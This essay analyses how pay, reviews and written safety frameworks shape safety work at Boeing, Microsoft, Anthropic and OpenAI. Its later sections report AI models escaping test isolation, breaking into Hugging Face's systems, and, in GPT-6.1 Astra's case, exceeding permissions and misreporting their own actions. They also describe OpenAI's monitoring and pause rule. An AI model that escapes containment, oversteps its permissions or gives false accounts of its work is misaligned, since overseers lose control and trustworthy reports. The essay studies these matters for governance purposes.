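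The bonus probably matters less to a delegated engineer than the supervisor does, because the bonus depends on a score for the whole division, which one refused signature barely changes. A smaller pay rise or a bad furlough ranking from the supervisor falls entirely on the engineer.

Boeing also agreed in 2024 to buy most of Spirit AeroSystems, which had been part of Boeing until 2005, and completed the purchase in December 2025. Boeing can now set the same rules for the people who build the fuselage and the people who finish the aircraft. But the door plug accident involved Boeing's own process for removing parts, so common ownership alone would not have ensured that the removal was recorded.

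Each delegated employee now also has a named contact at the FAA and access to a confidential ombudsperson at Boeing. Boeing moved those with the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience. Reports through Speak Up rose by 220 percent from 2023 to 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Employees may have come to trust the system more, had more to report, or paid more attention to safety after the door plug accident.

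Repeated surveys of the delegated staff are better evidence:

| Year | Who ran the survey | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared retaliation or other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 40% or 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | An outside firm, for Boeing | 14% | 24% |

Aviation Week gives 40 percent for 2019, while AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives 44 percent. Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that in the FAA's own 2021 survey, 35 percent raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence.

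Part of the drop to 14 percent in 2022 may come from new questions, which the outside firm developed with the FAA. Fear of retaliation fell much less than reported interference, and by 2022 more people feared retaliation for reporting interference than said they had encountered any.

Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, thought that engineers had "lingering doubt" because they had not yet seen the new system work. Those who described interference mostly gave examples from the past. He added that around 20 percent of employees at any large multinational report a fear of retaliation. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the result terrible and said that nobody should fear retaliation. They may both be right, since 24 percent fearing retaliation can be close to normal for a large company and still far too high for people who certify aircraft. The 14 percent figure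 for interference may also be too low, because people who fear retaliation may be reluctant to mention interference even in a survey.

Tom Galantowicz, who led the delegated organisation, said the survey showed progress but that more work remained. He also admitted that Boeing had done too little to tell staff what happened after someone raised a concern. If Soltes is right, publishing those outcomes could reduce fear more than another course on how to report.

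Boeing surveyed more than 900 delegated employees again in 2025, and 62 percent replied. It reported a statistically significant improvement in perceptions of interference since 2022. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small.

In a company-wide survey in early 2025, 67 percent of Boeing employees said they were proud to work there, down from 91 percent in 2013, according to Flying's *Boeing Attempts to Shift Culture After Employee Survey Shows Morale Issues*. By November 2025, answers had improved on every question from that survey, according to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026). Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, credited Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, with many safety improvements but said the company needed to do more, OPB reported (2025).

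### Applying this to AI developers

Boeing's warning about new methods applies even more to AI. The rules for testing an aircraft's structure change slowly, but AI developers have to keep inventing tests as their models gain abilities. The person who designs a quicker test is often the best qualified to judge whether it is good enough. But that person may also have promised a product team that the test would save two weeks, so someone else should decide whether to accept it.

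A developer also can't make its testers independent by changing who they report to if the head of a product team still influences their pay or assignments. Boeing's surveys suggest that staff may keep fearing retaliation for years after managers start behaving better, so a developer that protects its testers only after a scandal will struggle to regain their trust.

The biggest difference between Boeing and AI developers is that an aircraft can't carry passengers without a regulator's certificate, so a delegated engineer who refuses to sign has legal backing. A tester at an AI developer can usually rely only on the company's own policy, which executives can change. Airbus also has to get its aircraft certified, which limits how much safety work either company can skip to get ahead of the other. AI developers have no comparable assurance about their rivals.

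A tester at an AI developer can escape a manager's sanctions by changing jobs more easily than a Boeing engineer can, because several AI developers compete for people who can test their models and few companies build large airliners.

Aviation also has a long record of accidents and a public body that investigates them. The NTSB traced a hole in a fuselage to four bolts that went missing during a particular repair. When an AI model causes harm, investigators may struggle to show that a particular skipped test would have revealed the problem. That makes it harder to hold anyone responsible and gives a manager less reason to worry about asking a tester to sign off.

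## Microsoft: security in every employee's review

Boeing tried to protect the thousand or so employees who approve its aircraft. Microsoft made cybersecurity, the work of keeping intruders out of the systems that it and its customers use, part of every employee's performance review. Its workforce numbered 223,000 in June 2026, according to Expansión's *Microsoft ofrece retiros a 60,000 trabajadores tras acumular miles de despidos* (2026). Testing AI models is different work, but it creates the same difficulty for managers, because both tasks take time away from products that customers notice and the result of doing either well is that nothing goes wrong.

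### Two intrusions and a verdict

In May and June 2023 the Chinese hacking group Storm-0558 apparently broke into the Microsoft-hosted mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials, GeekWire reported. In January 2024 Microsoft revealed that Russian state-sponsored hackers had reached its internal systems and executives' email. It later said they had also got into some of its source code.

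The Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, investigated the first intrusion. In April 2024 it called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company's chief executive and directors should oversee the fixes themselves. The review board also found that the intrusion was preventable and that a series of decisions had given security investment too little priority, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*.

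VietnamPlus also reports that Microsoft stopped ranking employees against each other in November 2013 and from then on judged them on their own impact, their help to colleagues, and what they achieved by building on other people's work. Engineers could present security work as impact, but preventing an intrusion is harder to demonstrate than building a new feature.

In May 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees who faced a choice between security and another priority to "do security", even if that sometimes meant putting it ahead of new features. Bill Gates had started a similar drive in 2002, but 22 years later the review board still found the company's security culture inadequate. This time, Microsoft also changed pay and performance reviews.

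### From a memo to a bonus

Microsoft began with its senior leaders, announcing in *Security above all else* in May 2024 that part of their pay would depend on progress against the company's security plans. The plans covered six areas, and many of the targets were absolute, such as giving 100 percent of user accounts a sign-in method that resists phishing. Senior leaders would review progress every week and the board every quarter. Microsoft also appointed deputy chief information security officers, who share responsibility for security with the engineering teams.

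On August 5, 2024, Kathleen Hogan, then head of human resources, announced the Security Core Priority for the rest of the staff in a memo that GeekWire published. Each employee records a security priority in Connect, the company's review system. One part contains elements common to everyone, and an optional second part lets employees say what they will do in their own role. Employees and managers then discuss "progress and impact" in their regular reviews, usually two or three times a year. Reviews and priorities are factors in bonuses, but Microsoft did not say how much security could raise or lower a bonus. Hogan's memo does not mention promotion.

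The optional part of the scheme probably has the most effect. An engineer in charge of the digital keys that prove a user's identity could use it to promise to replace all of them automatically by March, and a manager could check that. If the engineer leaves that part blank, the review contains no promise about the keys.

Because security is part of every employee's review, nobody at Microsoft can say that it belongs only to the security team. The requirement also covers people with little influence over security, much as Continental's bonus covered telephone reservation staff. Hogan asked all employees to speak up, and Microsoft planned to recruit at least 5 percent of them, or roughly 11,000 people, as "security ambassadors" from autumn 2025. Ambassadors advise their colleagues and pass on feedback, but they cannot penalise anyone.

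Enforcement therefore falls to the line manager, who often also has to get products out on time. If a manager marks down a fast engineer for neglecting security, the engineer may resent it and the release may be late. Hogan's memo leaves the conversation to the employee and the manager, although Microsoft could have let the deputy security officers judge this part of the review.

An invented example shows how weak the resulting penalty could be. Suppose an engineer has a $30,000 bonus, and a tenth of it depends on security. An engineer who neglects security completely loses $3,000 if the manager notices, or $300 on average if the manager notices one time in ten. Suppose also that neglecting security lets the engineer finish a feature early, which raises the chance of a promotion worth $40,000 by five percentage points. That is worth $2,000 on average, so the engineer comes out $1,700 ahead.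 The manager would have to notice the neglect two times in three to erase that advantage.

### What security was worth to executives

The tenth in that example is the weight that Microsoft's directors gave to security in Nadella's own cash bonus. The year to June 2025 was the first in which security counted towards executive pay, according to GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025). The weights and awards in Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, imply the following targets for Nadella:

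| Part of target pay | Amount | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Cash bonus, 70% | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus, 10% | $0.75 million | Security |
| Cash bonus, 20% | $1.5 million | Products and customers; culture |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth, adjusted for shareholder return |

Security determined 1.25 percent of Nadella's target pay of $60 million. The directors scored him at 140 percent on security, out of a possible 200, compared with 160 for products and customers and 155 for culture. He received $1.05 million of his $9.56 million bonus for security. A score of zero would have reduced his total reported pay of $96.4 million by about 1 percent. By comparison, Boeing's commercial division based 60 percent of its annual bonus on safety and quality after the door plug accident.

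The stock award mattered far more, and 70 percent of it depended on growth in cloud revenue. The award gave executives some reason to care about security, because a bad enough intrusion could drive away customers and depress the share price. But it rewarded them only for preventing failures that customers or investors would punish.

Half of the cash bonus for Nadella's senior colleagues depended on performance outside the financial targets. Microsoft published a single score for that half, without a separate score for security. Three of the four executives scored 156.67, which fits an average of three equally weighted categories like Nadella's. If that is how they were scored, security determined about a sixth of their cash bonus, though they too received most of their pay in stock.

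Shareholders can check how Microsoft scored the financial part. It set a revenue target of $290.64 billion, achieved $289.18 billion, and published the minimum and maximum. For security, it set no numerical targets and listed only what the directors might consider, including faster response to threats, reduction of risk, customer trust and a security-minded culture. The directors' reasons for the security score of 140 included the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, progress in all six areas, a new programme with European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of these reasons describe effort and outreach, and a shareholder could not use them to work out why the score was 140 rather than 90.

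Executives could game a published security target, much as Continental's staff gamed the 15-minute mark. Leaving the score to directors' judgement makes that harder, and lets them mark an executive down for a disaster that no target anticipated. But directors can also score generously without anyone being able to prove it.

Changes in Nadella's total bonus are a poor measure of his performance on security. The bonus rose from $5.2 million in 2024 to $9.56 million in 2025, but he had asked for a reduction in 2024. In the year to June 2026 it rose again, to $10.3 million, while his total pay fell by about 6 percent to $90.6 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes a lower cash bonus to weak Xbox revenue. That seems to conflict with the reported increase, and in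 2025 Xbox revenue counted towards the stock award, not the cash bonus. If the 2025 weights still applied in 2026, moving the security score from zero to the maximum would have changed the bonus by only $1.5 million, so nobody can infer the score from the total.

The employee scheme was still running in 2025, when Microsoft described it as an ongoing responsibility of every employee. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* named security, quality and AI innovation as the company's three core business priorities. Rediff reported that Microsoft excluded security staff when it offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in October 2026. This suggests that Microsoft still values its security specialists, but it is only indirect evidence of how managers judge everyone else.

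The job cuts may also weaken the scheme. Microsoft cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025 and about 4,800 more in July 2026, according to Expansión. In Freeman and colleagues' survey, people with secure jobs were more willing to act against a shirking colleague. Someone who fears the next round of cuts also has good reason to focus on whatever their manager is most likely to notice.

### Training records and safer systems

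Microsoft has published many figures about its security drive. Some count what employees did, and others record changes to the company's defences. The main ones come from Microsoft's own account of its security culture and from Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*, which summarised the company's progress report of April 2025:

| Reported result | What it measures |
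|---|---|
| Every employee had a security priority by December 2024 | Staff activity |
| 99% of employees completed each required training course | Staff activity |
| All 14 deputy security officers completed a risk inventory | Staff activity |
| 93% of Microsoft's own services had a plan for using tagged network addresses | Planning |
| 20% of its own network addresses were tagged | Change in defences |
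| 28,000 high-risk users moved to a locked-down system | Change in defences |

Microsoft wanted to divide its network into small segments, which involved tagging addresses. Nearly all teams had a plan when four-fifths of the addresses still had no tag, so a manager who asked only about plans would not have learned how much tagging remained.

The training figure is even weaker evidence of security. The required courses take a total of 90 minutes a year, and an employee who completes them all can still leave a password in code. The courses received higher ratings than before, but those ratings don't measure whether employees can spot a phishing email.

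None of the figures in the table measures harm. Microsoft also said that new policies and detection methods had helped stop $4 billion in attempted fraud. That figure is closer to an outcome, but it depends partly on how much fraud criminals attempted, and it excludes the fraud that succeeded.

It is also hard to tell how much of the technical progress came from reviews and pay. Microsoft could move 28,000 people to a locked-down system by a central decision, regardless of their reviews. The equivalent of 34,000 engineers would presumably have improved its defences without any change to reviews. Microsoft credits executive pay with measurable improvements, especially in keeping passwords and other secrets out of its code. This is plausible, because software can scan code for exposed secrets and executives can see the count fall. But Microsoft designed the scheme, and its claim isn't based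 on a comparison with a group whose pay stayed the same.

Microsoft gave most employees access to the security priority in August 2024 and the rest later. In the months between, it could have made a comparison like Knez and Simester's at Continental by measuring exposed secrets, or the time teams took to fix known flaws, in the two groups.

Counting later intrusions would be a poor test of the scheme. Suppose Microsoft had suffered an average of two serious intrusions a year and the scheme cut this to one. If intrusions happen independently, there would still be about a 26 percent chance of two or more in a given year. If the scheme had achieved nothing, there would be about a 41 percent chance of one or none. One year's count therefore wouldn't prove that the scheme had worked or failed. Attackers may also exploit code written a decade before the scheme began, and better monitoring may reveal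 intrusions that Microsoft would once have missed.

Investigating one incident in detail could reveal more than the count. If the weakness arose after August 2024, investigators could ask whether an engineer skipped a required step, whether the manager knew, and what the manager did at the next review. If the engineer who skipped the step still received a full bonus and a promotion, the scheme failed in that case, regardless of how many employees had completed their training.

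### Rewarding what a manager can count

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, strongly rewarding that task draws effort away from the other. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary, even if its measure of the rewarded task is perfect.

Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week between building features, which a manager can count, and safety testing, whose quality the manager can't see. The engineer takes some pride in both but tires of each, so the first hour on either task gives 40 points of satisfaction, the next 39, and so on. On a flat salary, the engineer spends 20 hours on each.

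Now the firm adds a bonus that is worth b points to the engineer for every hour of feature work. The engineer moves time from testing to features until the last hour of each is equally attractive, which leaves

testing hours = 20 − b/2.

A bonus of 10 points leaves 15 hours for testing, and a bonus of 40 leaves none. If the firm gains $100 from each hour of feature work and $150 from each hour of testing, the 10-point bonus lowers the value of the engineer's week from $5,000 to $4,750, even before the firm pays the bonus. The manager sees only that feature work has risen by 25 percent, and may well conclude that the bonus is a success.

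The engineer in this example still cares about safety and values each hour of testing as much as before, but feature work now brings greater rewards. Appeals to conscience may therefore achieve little while the rest of the review rewards speed.

The firm could restore the balance by also awarding 10 points for each hour of good testing. If managers can recognise only half of the good testing, the award has to double to 20 points, as the sanction did in the firm of 100 people. Awarding points for completed tests regardless of quality would again encourage superficial ones. Microsoft's scheme has the same weakness wherever a manager accepts a completed course or a filed priority as proof of secure work.

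Another remedy is to reward features less. Holmström and Milgrom also showed why a firm might pay some employees a bonus for easily measured work and others a salary for the rest. An AI developer could pay its testers a salary with no bonus for launches, as long as product managers had no say in that salary.

### AI use as a measure of performance

In early 2026, some of the largest technology companies were adding employees' use of AI, a measure unrelated to safety, to performance reviews. Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It* reported that Google had begun to consider AI use in some software engineers' reviews. A Google spokeswoman said managers may do so, depending on the role, but don't have to. Meta's new review system would also take AI use into account, according to people familiar with it, and can track how many lines of code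 an engineer wrote with AI.

At Amazon's cloud division, managers can see engineers' AI use on a dashboard. AI use isn't a factor in reviews, but a person familiar with the matter said managers consider it when they decide promotions. Salesforce doesn't require a particular level of AI use for a good review, although its spokeswoman described use and performance as intertwined. Microsoft's managers ask about AI use in performance discussions, and employees are supposed to quantify it.

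These companies have a commercial reason to insist, because several of them sell AI tools. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told the newspaper that such tools are harder to sell if the seller can't make them work for its own staff.

Counting AI use is risky because the care that should go with it is hard to count. One engineer might accept 1,000 lines of AI-written code after a glance, while another spends two days checking the same 1,000 lines and finds a serious flaw. A system that counts lines gives both the same credit, and the first engineer has two extra days to produce more. At an AI developer, some of that code may be part of the safety tests.

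AI use can also make more time for safety work. If AI tools cut the time an engineer needs for features from 20 hours to 12, the engineer could spend the other 8 on testing. The tools could also write tests that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But how the 8 hours are used depends on the manager, and if the manager asks for more features, the engineer will have no extra time for testing.

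A Google manager who is free to ignore AI use can also ask how carefully an engineer checked the results, so the pressure should be weaker than under a fixed quota. Microsoft employees have had to answer for both AI use and security. They are supposed to quantify their AI use, while Hogan asked in the memo for a discussion of security. A manager comparing two employees may find the AI-use numbers easier to defend.

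### Security pay and AI safety

Microsoft has disclosed that security work counts toward employees' pay, but security is only part of AI safety. Stopping thieves from copying an AI model is clearly security work, but discovering that the model gives dangerous medical advice probably doesn't count under the indicators Microsoft lists.

Microsoft puts the second kind of work under "responsible AI", which includes testing and monitoring models to prevent harm. When Microsoft's directors explained 2025 pay, they gave Nadella's promotion of responsible AI innovation as one of many reasons for his culture score. They also credited Brad Smith, the company's president, with supporting stronger responsible AI practices. But responsible AI had no weight of its own and was not an indicator for any category. An executive could neglect it and still score well on culture for other things, such as sustainability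 and inclusion.

A company that gave AI safety its own weight in executive pay would have to decide what to measure. Paying executives more when testers found fewer dangerous abilities would give them a reason to want less thorough tests, while paying them more when testers found many would probably lead to a lot of trivial findings.

Random checks of the work would avoid some of this. Suppose a team marks 300 tests as complete, and someone outside its chain of command examines the full records of 15 chosen at random. If the team skipped 30 of the 300, there is about an 80 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If it skipped 150, the sample will almost certainly include one. The checker would still have to judge whether the 300 were the right tests, and for that the company needs a written standard for adequate testing.

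## Written safety standards at Anthropic and OpenAI

A manager can fairly penalise an engineer for an inadequate safety test only if the company has said what an adequate test is. Anthropic and OpenAI do this mainly in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which risks they test for and what they must do before training or releasing a model. These policies change often. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. OpenAI was rewriting its main framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

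### Who tests, who approves and who hears complaints

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI has two documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the risks that the company considers most serious, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European law. They divide responsibility as follows:

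| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff evaluate models; a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards |
| Deciding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Overseeing | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
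| Hearing of problems | The officer, another executive, or a director | "Employee escalation" is one way of detecting safety incidents |
| Responding | "Appropriate and proportional corrective action" | Finding the root cause and fixing it |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the trust is an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI said in its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework go to the leadership "for final decisions".

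Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions bonuses, promotion or dismissal. The term "corrective action" could mean firing somebody or writing a new checklist. OpenAI's document assigns legal compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, and refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how OpenAI decides to release models. Both documents describe what the company must do but include very little about what happens to an engineer who skips a test, though either developer may have disciplinary rules that it doesn't publish.

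Anthropic is more specific about complaints. Staff can report a possible breach anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In May 2025 the policy named only the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as a recipient of anonymous reports. Now staff can also go to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO", and if the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. The RSO approves Risk Reports with the chief executive, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, so an employee who thinks the RSO approved a careless assessment needs someone else to report it to.

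Anthropic also relies on employees to notice problems. It shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026 it promised complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it narrowed the group because the company was growing and some information was very sensitive. Other employees get a lightly redacted version, so a tester among them may be unable to check whether the report describes their own work correctly.

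### A 30-minute rule

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a rule much more precise than anything in the frameworks. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), software monitors training and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to "pause the activity".

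A manager can tell whether the teams followed this rule by checking the time. The teams must stop if they are unsure, so whoever wants to continue has to justify it. The rule's weakness is that three teams get the alert, so each can leave the unpopular decision to the others.

OpenAI soon had to use the rule. On September 20 a model in training got around its isolation from the internet and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. Staff may have wrongly judged the alarm false at first, or it may not have had the top priority that starts the 30-minute limit. But because OpenAI had published the limit, outsiders can see that the delay needs explaining, and a manager can ask each team what it did during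 the delay.

OpenAI also kept people from continuing some work until they had done the required safety work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, on training runs that didn't yet meet the new requirements. However long it took to meet them, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". A researcher in that position loses time by neglecting the security work, so managers have less need to punish anyone. The researcher still has a reason to declare the work finished too early, so someone else has to check it.

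These measures took a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring a model takes about a fifth as much computing power as running it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this commitment and how the policy changed. In February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter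 measures "unilaterally".

Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's earlier policy made exceptions based on what other developers did, so the company's statement that it applied whether or not they took similar precautions isn't quite accurate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI analysis, traces how these exceptions grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards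 if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The 2026 revision dropped the general promise to which these were exceptions.

In its place Anthropic published a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that it will grade itself on. It also made some promises that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
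|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All rivals with such models, or close to them, have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

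If a rival is close behind and careless, none of these promises requires a delay, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. Engineers would also be under the most pressure to cut a test short in that situation. The second promise's condition is also hard to meet, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. If there were four rivals, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four would do so is only 41 percent.

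GovAI considers the fear that other companies will now weaken their own commitments, which is reasonable because 11 others adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first. GovAI also sees a case for companies being honest about what they can promise under competitive pressure. A developer that leaves a promise in its policy while expecting to break it misleads the public and teaches its staff that executives can waive rules when they are inconvenient.

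Anthropic's argument about rivals is harder to assess. It assumes that rivals would hardly slow down if Anthropic paused. Economic models of the race support or contradict this assumption depending on the number of developers, the size of the prize and whether rivals can see the pause.

The revision had mixed effects on enforcement. Anthropic gave staff more ways to report a breach, and in March it published a procedure for asking informally whether something would count as a breach. But an employee who could once have argued that the company had to stop because a required safeguard was missing would now often have to argue that the case for safety isn't strong enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on that.

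### Comparing risk with rivals' models

At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to the risk their models add compared with competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and it drew immediate criticism. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would do this only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer.

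The reasoning is sound in some cases. Someone who wants help making a weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so extra safeguards on a second model may protect nobody. Williams and colleagues argue that before relying on this reasoning, a developer must correctly judge that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Developers struggle to measure the abilities and safeguards of their own models, and they know much less about a competitor's.

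The third judgement fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a missing safeguard leads to dangerous medical advice for one user in a million. A rival that has 10 million users and lacks the safeguard causes 10 cases. If a developer with 500 million users drops its own safeguard to match the rival, it causes 500 more. Two models can also do more damage together than either could alone if each is good at a different part of a harmful task.

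Small increases in risk can also add up. If companies treat any increase of up to 5 percent as too small to matter, ten 5 percent increases in a row would raise the total risk by 63 percent. Safeguards could also weaken suddenly if one careless release prompted several developers to lower theirs at once. Williams and colleagues point out that no aviation regulator would let a company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

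Anthropic now requires both its board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. In such cases, Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements take the decision away from executives who may be eager to release, though they don't make the comparison any more accurate.

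### When the standard can move

Suppose an engineer has to show that a filter for weapons questions withstands 300 known tricks, but stops testing after 90. A rival has just released a similar model with hardly any filter, and the engineer's manager says the other 210 tests would make nobody safer.

The engineer shirked unless the company's leaders had already lowered the requirement to 90. But if the engineer stopped on Tuesday and a colleague objected on Wednesday, the manager might still persuade the leaders to lower the requirement on Friday. The colleague would then seem pedantic, despite having been right at the time. The relative-risk clauses don't authorise an individual engineer to do less, but anyone can use the same reasoning to justify it, and few colleagues know enough about the rival's model to disagree.

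This weakens sanctions even when managers notice every thin test. In the firm of 100 people, a sanction of 16 was enough to deter shirking if the firm caught half of all cases. Suppose the firm still notices half but can prove a breach in only a third of those, because the others might have been legitimate exceptions. The chance of a sanction drops to one in six, so the sanction needed to deter shirking rises to 48. With a rival close behind, the sanction needed rises from 36 to 108.

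Fixed rules can also have bad effects, as Anthropic's first year with its policy shows. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists requirements it had not fully met by October 2024. It finished one round of testing three days late because staff were refining their methods. Some tests left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these failures posed more than a minimal risk.

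The three-day delay is a good argument for flexibility, because punishing the late team would have taught others to hand in worse work on time. The policy originally required tests every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months after finding that the three-month schedule made teams favour frequent testing over thorough testing.

The missing techniques are closer to shirking, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic disclosed the gaps internally and started tracking them. But one of the two lessons it drew from the whole list was that its policies needed more flexibility, and it changed the policy on the missing safety margin to match what its testers could do. That may have been sensible, since nobody could predict the margin reliably. However, if a company changes the rule after every breach, its staff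 will learn to expect a change.

A developer could fix the standard for each model before testing starts and still keep most of the flexibility. Testers could depart from the standard for a good reason if someone outside the product team approved the change in writing first. In the example of the 300 tricks, a colleague would then only need to compare two dates.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

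Flexible standards also let managers be stricter than the written rules. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model went beyond its permissions without checking back and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It was more deceptive in this way than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

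Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the decision a trade-off. Developers want a model that keeps going when a task gets hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at that. But a more persistent model may also continue when it should stop and ask.

This is a clear case of managers accepting a delay because of safety tests. They accepted it the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. The testers' work had a visible result, which should make other testers more willing to report bad news.

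The written rules may not have required the decision. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory", except for the risk of AI improving itself, and Jain spoke of a "bar" without tying it to a published threshold. If the rules did not require the decision, OpenAI could have released the model and still followed the framework strictly. Different managers could use the same discretion to release a similar model next time, and staff who objected would have no written rule to cite.

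The decision was also easier than some. Customers dislike a model that misreports its own work, so the defect was a commercial problem as well as a danger. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because of the Hugging Face breach, and earlier that month its chief executive had joined others in calling for slower AI development. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be a danger that customers can't see, found when nobody outside is scrutinizing the company and a rival is about to launch.

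OpenAI has since made some of this caution routine. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't make clear when the group has to be involved.

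### METR and the speed of progress at Anthropic

A dispute about Anthropic's reporting shows that a careless assessment can be hard to tell from an honest one. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it had before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible major cause, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

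METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on November 5, 2026 that scores on an index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In a separate review that month, it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

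The estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, and the interval extends well above and below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic and Cotra could agree that the company had met the threshold without agreeing on how fast it was already progressing.

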